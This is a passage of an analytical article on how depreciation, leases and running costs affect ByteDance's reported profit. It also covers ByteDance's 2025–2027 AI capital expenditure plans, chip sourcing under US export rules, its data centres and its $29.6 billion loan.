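*GOOG 10 K 2025*, the annual report of Google's owner, Alphabet, describes the usual method. The company starts charging depreciation only once an asset is ready for use, then charges the same amount every year of its expected life. If the server is expected to last five years, its depreciation is $48,000 a year.

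| Period | Cash paid | Charge against profit | Value left in the accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | $240,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $0 | $24,000 | $216,000 |
| Second half of 2026 | $0 | $24,000 | $192,000 |
| 2027 | $0 | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| 2028 to 2030 | $0 | $144,000 | $0 |

If the server still works in 2031, the company can use it with no further depreciation. If the company scraps it at the end of 2028, it has to record the remaining $96,000 of depreciation by then. According to the newsletter Deep Quarry, Amazon's decision to retire some equipment early added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, and Amazon expected it to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $600 million.

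Alphabet's accounts show how long the delay can be when a company is buying quickly. The original cost of its property and equipment grew by about $95 billion during 2025, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that extracts tables from American company filings. Its annual depreciation rose by only $5.8 billion, to $21.1 billion, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of Alphabet Inc. from 31 Dec 2021 to 31 Dec 2025*.

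### How long a server lasts

Profit depends partly on how long managers estimate a server will be useful. The $240,000 server costs $60,000 a year over four years but only $40,000 over six. The invented advertising company, with $50 million of servers and an operating profit of $30 million, used a five-year life. Its operating profit would be $27.5 million with a four-year life and $31.7 million with a six-year life, a 15% increase with the same customers and machines.

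The effect is larger on servers that a company already owns. Suppose the $240,000 server had a four-year life and is now two years old. The company still has $120,000 to charge over two years, or $60,000 a year. If it decides that the server will last six years in all, it spreads the $120,000 over four years, which halves the annual charge to $30,000. On a new server, the same change would cut the charge by only a third.

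In January 2025, Meta extended the life of certain servers and network equipment from five years to 5.5 and said this would cut its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). It had $68.4 billion of such equipment at the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Spreading that full cost over the longer period would save only $1.2 billion a year, but the expected saving was larger because much of the equipment was already partly depreciated, and six months was a larger share of its remaining life. The final saving was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, according to Hudson Labs, a firm that extracts data from company filings.

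Amazon did the opposite that same month. It had raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them a year later, according to edgar.tools (2026). Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon attributing the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon expected the cut to lower its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion.

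| Company | Life of servers at the end of 2025 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | some cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | raised from 5 in January 2025 |

Investors still disagree about whether these useful lives are too long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports an estimate by Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal doesn't think this settles the matter, because a chip can keep running long after newer ones do the same work far more cheaply.

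ByteDance has not published the useful lives it uses to calculate depreciation. Five years is a reasonable assumption, since it falls at the short end of what the American companies use. ByteDance might be able to justify a longer period, because a Chinese company that struggles to buy the most advanced chips has more reason to keep its old ones.

### Costs that reduce profit at once

If the same company rents a server for $80,000 a year, it deducts the whole $80,000 from that year's profit. A company that switches from buying servers to renting them can therefore report lower profit at first, even while spending less cash on AI.

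Under American rules, a company that rents a data centre on an ordinary operating lease spreads the fixed rent evenly over the lease. Under IFRS, a company records nearly any lease longer than a year as an asset and charges depreciation and interest instead of rent. The yearly totals differ a little, but either way most of a year's rent reduces profit in about the year the company uses the building.

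Leases can also distort comparisons of capital expenditure. In July 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company was extending the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). With this change, a 15-year lease covers 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rentals, which the company excludes from capital expenditure. Microsoft adjusted its forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason, and Hood said its investment expectations had otherwise not changed.

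Electricity is simpler. Alphabet includes energy among the costs of running its technical infrastructure and charges it as it uses it.

Researchers' pay is also usually deducted from profit immediately, even when the model they are building will earn money for years. In principle, a company can treat some software development costs as an asset and spread them over time, but Alphabet did this only for immaterial amounts in 2025. The electricity and rented computing used to train a model are also mostly deducted immediately, so a training run reduces profit by the same amount whether it succeeds or fails.

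Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, costs money every time someone asks a question. If the user pays nothing, as with most chatbots' basic versions, there is no revenue to offset that cost. Part of the cost is wear on the company's own servers, which is already counted in depreciation, so adding an estimate of the full cost of inference to an estimate of depreciation would count those servers twice.

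Companies also deduct advertising costs from profit immediately, as Alphabet did with $9.9 billion in 2025. If ByteDance pays another company to advertise Doubao, its costs go up. If it promotes Doubao in Douyin, where it owns the advertising space, it pays nobody but may lose revenue from an advertiser who would have bought the slot. Promotion in Douyin wouldn't appear in any total of AI spending.

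### The extra depreciation in early 2026

Reports and estimates suggest that ByteDance's capital expenditure was about $21 billion to $25 billion in 2025, and that it was spending at an annual rate of $30 billion to $70 billion in 2026. Suppose it bought equipment evenly through each year, put it all to use immediately and depreciated it over five years.

At the low end, the $21 billion of purchases from 2025 costs $4.2 billion a year in depreciation, or $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026. ByteDance bought another $15 billion of equipment in those six months but had it for only three months on average, so that equipment adds $0.75 billion. In the first half of 2025, depreciation on that year's purchases was about $0.5 billion.

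| $ billion | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purchases in 2025 | 21 | 25 |
| Purchases in 2026, annual rate | 30 | 70 |
| Depreciation in first half of 2026 on 2025 purchases | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Depreciation in first half of 2026 on 2026 purchases | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Less depreciation in first half of 2025 on 2025 purchases | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Extra depreciation | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Depreciation before tax was therefore $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion higher than a year earlier. Most of the increase comes from the 2025 purchases. Raising the 2026 purchase rate from $30 billion to $70 billion adds only $1 billion, so the first-half profit is very weak evidence of how much ByteDance was buying at the time.

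Equipment from 2024 or earlier doesn't add to the increase in depreciation, because ByteDance was already depreciating it in the first half of 2025. The estimate is slightly too high because it ignores equipment that has since reached the end of its five-year depreciation period.

The other assumptions matter more. About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is servers and network equipment, according to edgar.tools, and the rest is mostly data centre land and buildings. Companies depreciate buildings over decades and do not depreciate land. If ByteDance spent 40% of the money on buildings with a 25-year life, the extra depreciation would be about a third lower.

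Some of ByteDance's purchases were probably not yet in use. At the end of 2025, unfinished or uninstalled assets made up 13% of Amazon's property and equipment at cost, 22% of Meta's and 23% of Alphabet's. If ByteDance's purchases came into use six months after payment, the calculation would exclude all of those from 2026 and include some from late 2024.

Uneven buying could raise the estimate. Yang's source said ByteDance's AI spending in 2025 was heaviest in the second half, so less of the equipment would have been in use early that year.

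| Assumption changed | Extra depreciation, before tax |
|---|---:|
| None | $2.3 to $3.6 billion |
| Four-year life | $2.9 to $4.5 billion |
| Six-year life | $1.9 to $3.0 billion |
| All 2025 purchases made from July to December | $2.9 to $4.3 billion |
| 40% spent on buildings with a 25-year life | $1.6 to $2.5 billion |
| Six months between payment and use | $1.8 to $2.5 billion |
| Both the buildings and the six-month wait | $1.2 to $1.7 billion |

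Accounting for the six-month wait requires a guess at how much ByteDance spent in 2024. The range in the table is based on 2024 spending of between 50% and 100% of the 2025 amount.

All these figures also overstate how much AI spending lowers profit, because they count every purchase as an AI purchase. Reports differ on AI's actual share. Yang writes that more than half of ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2026 was to go to AI processors and related infrastructure. KrASIA, in a translated article by Li Xiaoxia of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, instead applies "more than half" to the increase in spending. If spending rose from $23 billion to $50 billion, AI spending would be at least $25 billion by Yang's account but could be as low as about $13.5 billion by KrASIA's.

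The same arithmetic casts doubt on one explanation for the reported 70% fall in profit in 2025, which Yang's source attributed partly to spending on AI chips in the second half of the year. Even if ByteDance had bought all $21 billion to $25 billion of equipment between July and December, depreciation on it would have been only $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion by the end of the year. The reported fall was at least $23 billion, based on the usual figure for 2024 profit.

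### What running costs would have to explain

The shortfall of $6 billion to $9 billion is after tax, so the extra depreciation has to be measured after tax as well. ByteDance's tax rate isn't public. At an assumed 20%, the extra depreciation lowers net profit by $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, which is between a fifth and a half of the shortfall.

Even that is an overestimate, because depreciation adds to the shortfall only if it grew faster than revenue, and only by the excess. If every cost had grown by 30%, as revenue did, the margin would not have changed. If depreciation on all of ByteDance's equipment was $3 billion in the first half of 2025, the first $0.9 billion of the increase would only have kept pace with revenue. After tax, the remaining $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion would explain only $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion of the shortfall.

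The remaining $4 billion to $8 billion or so after tax, or $5 billion to $10 billion before tax, must come from running costs that grew faster than sales or from causes unrelated to AI. AI running costs could plausibly account for that much if they were already large. For example, if they tripled from $3 billion to $9 billion, they would account for $5.1 billion before tax (9 − 1.3 × 3).

There is little public evidence on ByteDance's AI running costs, so it is hard to establish whether they lowered its profit. In the spring of 2026, around the time its 2025 results leaked, the company told shareholders that spending on "technical resources" would rise further that year, according to KrASIA. KrASIA's sources expected this spending and the new American data security venture to keep the net margin under pressure. The report is useful because it predates the first-half figures and draws on what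 the company told its shareholders, but "technical resources" could mean servers, rented computing or both.

The best evidence on pay is the plan that gives AI staff virtual Doubao shares, granted at $10 and bought back at $13.08. A company that settles awards in cash generally has to update their recorded cost as their value changes, as Alphabet does with some awards at its smaller subsidiaries. If ByteDance does the same with free Doubao shares, the higher price adds $3.08 to the cost of each share that staff have already earned. The number of shares isn't public, but about 76 million at $13.08 would cost $1 billion.

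In March 2026, ByteDance launched a drive to recruit more than 7,000 interns, many of them in AI. This is probably not a large expense. At an assumed $3,000 a month each, 7,000 interns would cost $126 million over six months. A few hundred senior researchers with large share awards could easily cost more.

Tencent, a large Chinese rival that owns the messaging app WeChat, planned to double its research and development spending on AI in 2026 to more than 36 billion yuan ($5.2 billion), Yicai Global (2026) reported in March. The increase of about 18 billion yuan equals 2.4% of Tencent's 2025 revenue. The same share of ByteDance's first-half revenue would be $2.9 billion, a substantial part of the missing amount. This comparison is rough because some of Tencent's research spending may be depreciation on servers, and ByteDance may have increased its own research budget much more or much less.

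The cost of inference depends on how much text the models process, measured in tokens (short words or parts of words), and on the cost of each token. A company that processes 100 trillion tokens a day and pays 5 cents per million for electricity and rented machines would spend $5 million a day, or about $900 million over six months. At 20 cents per million, it would spend about $3.6 billion over the same period. Usage figures alone therefore can't show how much ByteDance spends on its free users.

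Doubao's promotion costs are just as uncertain, especially if much of the promotion happens inside ByteDance's own apps.

### Depreciation already on the way for 2027

Most of the depreciation on ByteDance's recent purchases has not yet reduced its profit. On the same assumptions as before, the half-yearly depreciation charge keeps rising until early 2027, even if the company buys nothing after 31 December 2026.

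| Half-year | Depreciation on purchases from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---:|
| First half of 2025 | $0.5 to $0.6 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.6 to $1.9 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $2.9 to $4.3 billion |
| Second half of 2026 | $4.4 to $7.8 billion |
| First half of 2027 | $5.1 to $9.5 billion |
| Second half of 2027 | $5.1 to $9.5 billion |

The charge for 2027 would be $10.2 billion to $19 billion, compared with $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion for 2025. Even if ByteDance had stopped buying at the end of June 2026, the 2027 charge would still be $7.2 billion to $12 billion.

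By the end of 2026, ByteDance would have charged against profit $9 billion to $15 billion of the $51 billion to $95 billion it had spent over the two years. It would have to charge the rest, at least $42 billion, in later years. Scrapping servers early would only bring the charges forward. ByteDance could reduce the yearly charges by assuming its equipment will last longer, as Meta did, or recover some of the money by selling equipment.

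Revenue growth would soften the effect. Depreciation on the 2025 and 2026 purchases was about 2.4% to 3.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If buying has stopped and revenue has grown another 30% by the first half of 2027, that share would rise to between 3.3% and 6.1%, lowering the pre-tax margin by roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points. If revenue doesn't grow, the margin would fall by about 2 to 4.5 points.

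ByteDance is unlikely to stop buying equipment. If it continues in 2027 at its 2026 rate, the new purchases would add $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion in charges in the first half of that year. The charge on equipment it already owns would still be several times larger.

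## What ByteDance plans to spend, and on what

Press reports say ByteDance set a preliminary capital expenditure budget of $23 billion for 2026, revised its plan to $30 billion, and discussed spending as much as $70 billion. No report gives the amount it has spent this year.

### The 2026 budget

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had a preliminary 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion). About 85 billion yuan of that was for AI processors, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), which summarizes the newspaper's article. The newspaper's sources said ByteDance could spend much more if it gained access to more advanced chips. Another summary, by the markets site investingLive, said the budget could still change.

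By early May 2026, the plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Feng (2026) in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips.

Eighteen days later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing a far larger sum. ByteDance reviews its plans every quarter and could spend $100 billion in 2027 if economic conditions are favourable, according to Rallies' short summary, *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*.

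| Date of report | Year of spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|
| January 2025 | 2025 | more than 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) | budget |
| December 2025 | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | preliminary budget |
| Early May 2026 | 2026 | more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | raised plan |
| Late May 2026 | 2026 | up to $70 billion | under discussion |
| May to August 2026 | 2027 | $100 billion | discussed, if conditions allow |

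The two reports from May are compatible, because "more than" $30 billion sets a minimum and "as much as" $70 billion sets a maximum. A total of $35 billion would fit both. But a reader who saw only Asia Tech Review's headline, *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, would think ByteDance had committed to spending the maximum.

In two later articles about ByteDance's bank loan, *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (19 August 2026) and *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (3 September 2026), 凤凰网 still describes the $70 billion as something the company was considering. Both may repeat Bloomberg's report from May, so they are only weak evidence that ByteDance had still not decided.

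*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend a combined $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Spending of $70 billion would be about half that total.

### How fast it would have to spend

ByteDance would have to increase its spending suddenly to reach $70 billion in 2026. Suppose it spent $2.5 billion a month from January, a rate of $30 billion a year. By the end of May it would have spent $12.5 billion, leaving $57.5 billion for the next seven months, or about $8.2 billion a month. If it kept to the old rate until the end of August, it would need to spend $12.5 billion a month for the rest of the year, five times the old rate.

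Deposits on equipment due in 2027 could account for some of that money. Even so, the company would struggle to find enough chips.

ByteDance was still discussing the $70 billion in late May, so that money can't have paid for much of the equipment it was using by the end of June. Its first-half purchases probably ran at an annual rate closer to $30 billion than $70 billion, which would put the extra depreciation nearer the bottom of the estimated $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. The $70 billion, though it is the figure readers are most likely to have seen with the news, therefore explains very little of the fall in first-half profit.

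The plans for 2027 are even less settled. The $100 billion was conditional from the start, and conditions have worsened since August. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne on 2 December, reported that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to Chinese suppliers, but had not decided how much. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, but the story does not include a total for ByteDance.

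### Two figures for 2025

Reports also disagree about what ByteDance spent in 2025. The Financial Times put it at about 150 billion yuan, while Rallies gives $25 billion.

In January 2025, two people told Reuters that ByteDance had set aside more than 150 billion yuan for the year, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI* (2025). The December report gave almost the same number before the year was over, so its sources may have been repeating the budget.

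Exchange rates explain only part of the difference. SiliconANGLE's *ByteDance sets aside about $20B for AI spending this year* (2025) converted 150 billion yuan into $20.6 billion in January 2025. At the average exchange rate for May 2026, when Bloomberg's report appeared, the same amount was worth $22.1 billion. That leaves almost $3 billion, or about 20 billion yuan, unexplained. ByteDance may have overspent its budget, or one figure may include items, such as certain leases, that the other excludes.

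Bloomberg's wording fits the higher figure for 2025 better. Its sources said that $70 billion would be more than double the 2025 amount. That is 2.8 times $25 billion but 3.4 times $20.6 billion, and an increase of 3.4 times would probably have been described as "more than triple".

If ByteDance spent $25 billion in 2025, that was 170 billion to 182 billion yuan, depending on the exchange rate. The preliminary 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan would then have been a cut of 6% to 12%, though the press reported it as an increase. The revised budget of 200 billion yuan would have been an increase of 10% to 18%, compared with 33% if the 2025 total was 150 billion yuan.

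### How much of the money is for AI

Journalists often treat ByteDance's whole capital expenditure budget as AI spending. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) presents the Financial Times's total as spending on AI infrastructure alone. Feng's article also calls the original 160 billion yuan "AI capex".

The December budget is the only one with a reported breakdown. AI processors accounted for 85 billion of the 160 billion yuan, or 53%. The other 75 billion could pay for buildings, storage, network equipment and ordinary servers. Some of that also supports AI, and Pandaily's summary says that most of the budget was for AI infrastructure. AI's share was therefore between 53% and nearly all of the budget.

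A figure of $70 billion could overstate ByteDance's 2026 AI spending by a factor of four. If the company spends $30 billion and the December proportions still hold, about $16 billion will go on AI processors. Total AI spending would be higher, because processors need buildings and cables, but it couldn't exceed $30 billion.

"AI" also covers businesses with very different finances. investingLive lists content recommendation and advertising among the uses of ByteDance's computing, alongside generative AI, which produces text or video. A processor used to choose the next Douyin video brings in advertising revenue almost immediately, while one used to answer free questions in Doubao may bring in nothing for years. Both would count as AI processors in the budget, but only spending on the second kind clearly fits the idea of a new investment that reduces profit.

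### Nvidia chips

The US and Chinese governments both control whether ByteDance can buy the best foreign chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It later approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's newest. As of Feng's report in May 2026, China had not yet allowed Chinese companies to import the H200.

ByteDance had planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited in GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. That is more than the 85 billion yuan preliminarily budgeted for all AI processors, so the purchases would have required a larger budget. This fits the Financial Times' report that spending could rise significantly if more chips became available.

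Adding the 100 billion to the 160 billion, for a total of 260 billion yuan, would overstate what ByteDance wanted to spend, because Nvidia chips would have replaced some of the other processors in the budget, though nobody has reported how many. ByteDance also could have spent the full 100 billion only if both governments agreed to the sales.

### Renting computing abroad

Chinese companies have partly avoided the export rules by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The chips stay in Malaysia, for example, while engineers in Beijing use them over the internet.

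The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how the rule works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies to the exporter, which needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Companies usually train large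 models on many thousands of chips.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several small sites, because the rule adds together linked data centres that work as one. It also covers chips that an operator already owns and later decides to use for a Chinese customer. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions themselves.

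TikTok may keep some of its foreign computing. The rule conditionally exempts commercial recommendation systems, including those of online shops and social media (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Choosing videos for TikTok users could qualify, but training a new Doubao or Seedance model presumably would not. Losing the rented computing could therefore hurt ByteDance's newer AI businesses more than TikTok, which earns most of the company's foreign revenue.

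The rule could also make ByteDance's capital expenditure a misleading measure of its AI spending. If ByteDance replaces $3 billion of rented computing with $3 billion of Chinese servers, its capital expenditure rises by $3 billion although it spends the same amount on AI. Its reported profit might improve at first, because companies deduct rent as they incur it but spread the cost of servers over several years.

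### Chinese chips

Chinese suppliers' share of ByteDance's budget was already growing before the November rule. Feng attributes the change to geopolitical risk and to pressure from Beijing to use more domestic chips. ByteDance's established Chinese suppliers of AI chips are Huawei and Cambricon, and Reuters' sources expect it to keep buying from both in 2027.

The company has also turned to smaller suppliers. It bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chipmaker, at a favourable price and was talking to other Chinese companies about possible orders, two sources told Liu (2026) in June. Analysts also named Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame among the smaller chipmakers. Having several suppliers gives ByteDance more bargaining power and some protection if one can't deliver, but its engineers have to adapt their software to each chip design.

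Neither the price nor the exact number of Iluvatar chips is public, so the order's share of the budget is unknown. Even a complete count of chips would be hard to compare with earlier purchases, because a chip's speed matters as much as its price. For example, if a Chinese chip costs half as much as an Nvidia chip but does a third of the work, the same amount of computing costs 50% more. ByteDance would also need three times as many chips, and the space and electricity to run them.

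ByteDance may not be able to buy enough Chinese-made chips, even if it has the money. Chinese factories can't meet demand, according to Reuters' sources, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding its output. Industry executives and analysts also told Reuters that relying on domestic chips could slow the development of Chinese AI models.

### Chips of its own

ByteDance is also designing its own AI chips, and two of Reuters' sources said in December that it planned to spend more on them. A company that runs the same few models billions of times can save money with a chip built only for that work, so inference is an obvious use. Such a chip is less flexible, and a major change in how the models work could make it less useful.

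*ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) describes another in-house design, a central processing unit (CPU). AI chips do most of a model's arithmetic, while CPUs coordinate the work of a server. CPUs have become more important as companies build AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and switch between programs. ByteDance has used an early version of its CPU since late 2025. It aimed to finish designing the next version by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year.

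The American chipmaker Qualcomm is helping to develop the CPU and secure factory capacity for it. Qualcomm has also agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of AI chips for its agent software, according to GMT8 Press, which cites a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. The two arrangements are separate, and a reader who confuses them could mistake the CPU for a replacement for Nvidia's AI chips.

The November rule makes it harder for foreign factories and packaging companies to handle advanced chips designed by Chinese companies without a licence. Reuters reported in November that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and was generally directing those designers to much older manufacturing processes. Qualcomm's involvement may help ByteDance, but neither company has said who would count as the CPU's designer under the rule.

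This work probably added little depreciation in the first half of 2026, because the new CPU was still a design. The chip engineers' pay would have reduced profit immediately, but ByteDance has never disclosed the amount.

### Dearer memory and scarce substrates

A larger budget doesn't necessarily buy more computing if prices also rise. If memory made up a fifth of the original 160 billion yuan, or 32 billion, and its price doubled, the same equipment would cost 192 billion yuan, close to the 200 billion in the revised plan. Memory's actual share of the budget isn't public, and Feng's source also mentioned a growing commitment to AI, so higher prices probably explain only part of the increase.

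Substrates, the thin, layered boards that connect chips to the rest of the server, are another bottleneck, and large AI chips need particularly complex ones. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance is competing for substrates with Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, the chip designer Hygon and companies that package chips. It also reports that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030.

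The figure of 100 billion yuan a year for substrates is surprisingly large. It exceeds the 85 billion yuan that ByteDance originally set aside for AI processors in 2026, and a substrate is only one part of a processor. If substrates made up a tenth of the cost of the finished chips, the chips would cost 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) a year, well above the $100 billion discussed for all capital expenditure in 2027. If substrates made up a quarter, the chips would still cost about $60 billion a year.

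ByteDance may expect enormous growth by 2030, or the 100 billion yuan may include other parts of chip packaging or long-term orders that the company will never complete. Until a better-sourced report explains the figure, it is good evidence that ByteDance is worried about supply, but it doesn't reliably show what the company will spend. Because the amount is for 2030, it doesn't belong in a calculation of 2026 costs.

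### Data centres in China

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, more than Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026) reported the estimate in October and gave the Chinese total as more than 24 gigawatts (GW), so ByteDance's share would be nearly 5 GW. The estimate draws on information on a thousand data centres and 60 operators, but ByteDance is privately owned, so its exact capacity is hard to establish.

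ByteDance leases most of this space. Typically, the landlord pays for the building and its power supply, and the tenant pays rent and installs its own servers. This keeps much of the construction cost out of ByteDance's capital expenditure, though leases can complicate the accounting. ByteDance therefore probably spends less of its budget on land and buildings than the 40% that the comparison with Alphabet might suggest, and more on servers.

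The 5 GW capacity figure covers far more than AI. The data centres also store and deliver Douyin's videos, run shopping services and presumably serve Volcano Engine's customers. Multiplying 5 GW by the cost per gigawatt of an AI data centre would therefore give a huge number that is a poor estimate of what ByteDance has spent on AI.

ByteDance's plans in China are larger still. It is building a data centre near Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, and is also a customer of the data-centre operator ChinData in the same area. According to an unconfirmed report, it has signed for 0.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity with another operator, Vnet. In September, Chinese media reported talks about a further 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which would more than double its capacity in the country. Like the $70 billion, the Ulanqab expansion was only under discussion, and even after an agreement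 is signed, filling the data centres with servers could take years.

### Data centres abroad

In January 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about half of that year's budget on AI infrastructure outside China, mainly data centres and network equipment, according to The Standard. ServerNews names partners or planned projects in several countries. Some of these countries are among the five where the November rule requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips, unless an American company is the final user.

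| Country | ByteDance's reported presence | One of the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres site in Johor | yes |
| Singapore | works with the operator DayOne | yes |
| Thailand | planned project | yes |
| Brazil | planned project | yes |
| Australia | planned project | no |
| Norway | leases from Green Mountain | no |
| Finland | works with Hyperco and DayOne | no |

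TikTok also uses Oracle's data centres in Texas. An earlier version of the American plan would have put Norway and South Africa on the list of countries, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). Dropping Norway from the list doesn't fully protect ByteDance's computing there, because the separate limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide.

DayOne may also depend on ByteDance. 황 reports that DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. Neither company appears to have confirmed this. If Reuters is right, a licence refusal could leave ByteDance without computing and DayOne without most of its revenue.

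Future projects look more vulnerable than existing ones. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project says that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never materialize. This is one person's guess, but his reason is plausible. He says operators reserved large amounts of electricity early to secure the price, expecting Chinese customers to take half of it. Some of the foreign capacity linked to ByteDance may therefore exist only as power contracts for unbuilt data centres.

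## How the spending is financed

ByteDance could probably pay for $30 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 with the cash its business brings in, but $70 billion would leave it roughly $22 billion short. In September it borrowed $29.6 billion from 28 banks, and it has agreed to sell a games company for more than $6 billion. Neither deal brought in money in the first half of the year.

### From profit to cash

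A profitable company can still run short of cash. The invented advertising company made a net profit of $20 million in the year it bought servers for $50 million. That profit was after deducting $10 million of depreciation and a $2 million fall in the value of shares it owns. Neither deduction involved a payment, so the business brought in $32 million in cash. After paying for the servers, the company ended the year with $18 million less in the bank.

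Converting profit to cash flow means adding back depreciation and other non-cash costs, then subtracting capital expenditure. Subtracting both depreciation and the purchase price would count the cost of the same servers twice.

Depreciation isn't a source of money. If ByteDance had assumed a shorter life for its servers, its profit would have been lower but its cash would have been the same, apart from any effect on tax.

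### A cash budget for 2026

The reported profit and spending figures are enough for a rough budget. The assumptions here are that ByteDance's second-half profit matches the $20 billion of the first half and that its equipment lasts five years. ByteDance is also assumed to have bought $23 billion of equipment in 2025 and $15 billion in the first half of 2026, since it was still only discussing the $70 billion in late May. In the second half it would then buy another $15 billion to reach $30 billion for the year, or $55 billion to reach $70 billion.

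| $ billion | Spending of $30 billion | Spending of $70 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Net profit | 40 | 38 |
| Plus depreciation | 8 | 10 |
| Cash from the business | 48 | 48 |
| Less capital expenditure | 30 | 70 |
| Cash left over | 18 | −22 |

The larger purchases add about $2 billion of depreciation and, ignoring tax, reduce profit by the same amount. The business therefore generates $48 billion of cash in both cases, the most ByteDance could spend on equipment without borrowing or using its savings.

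The assumptions could easily be wrong by several billion dollars, but probably not by enough to eliminate the surplus or the gap. The depreciation figure covers only equipment bought since January 2025, and including older equipment might add $5 billion of cash to both columns. A second-half profit of $15 billion would take $5 billion away. If the reported profit was calculated after deducting share-based pay, adding that back would also raise the cash figure.

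ByteDance may not have to borrow to cover the $22 billion shortfall. By the same arithmetic, it had about $20 billion left over in 2025, before any share buybacks, and it may have much more saved from earlier years. But China restricts how much money companies can move abroad, so profit that Douyin earns in yuan may be hard to spend on a data centre in Malaysia.

The $100 billion that ByteDance has discussed spending in 2027 would be much harder to finance. Even if cash from the business rose by a fifth, to about $58 billion, the company would be about $42 billion short that year.

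### The $29.6 billion loan

In June 2026, ByteDance was in preliminary talks with banks about borrowing roughly $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). The loan would add to its debt rather than just replace an older loan. Listed rivals could also sell shares, as Alibaba and the model developer Z.ai were both trying to do in September.

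Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026) reports that by 3 September, banks had offered more than $30 billion and ByteDance had increased the loan amount to $29.6 billion. The headline was slightly early, because the parties had not yet signed and the banks were still confirming how much each would lend, according to 第一财经's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (2026), published the same day. The parties signed in the second week of September, shortly before The Information published the first-half results.

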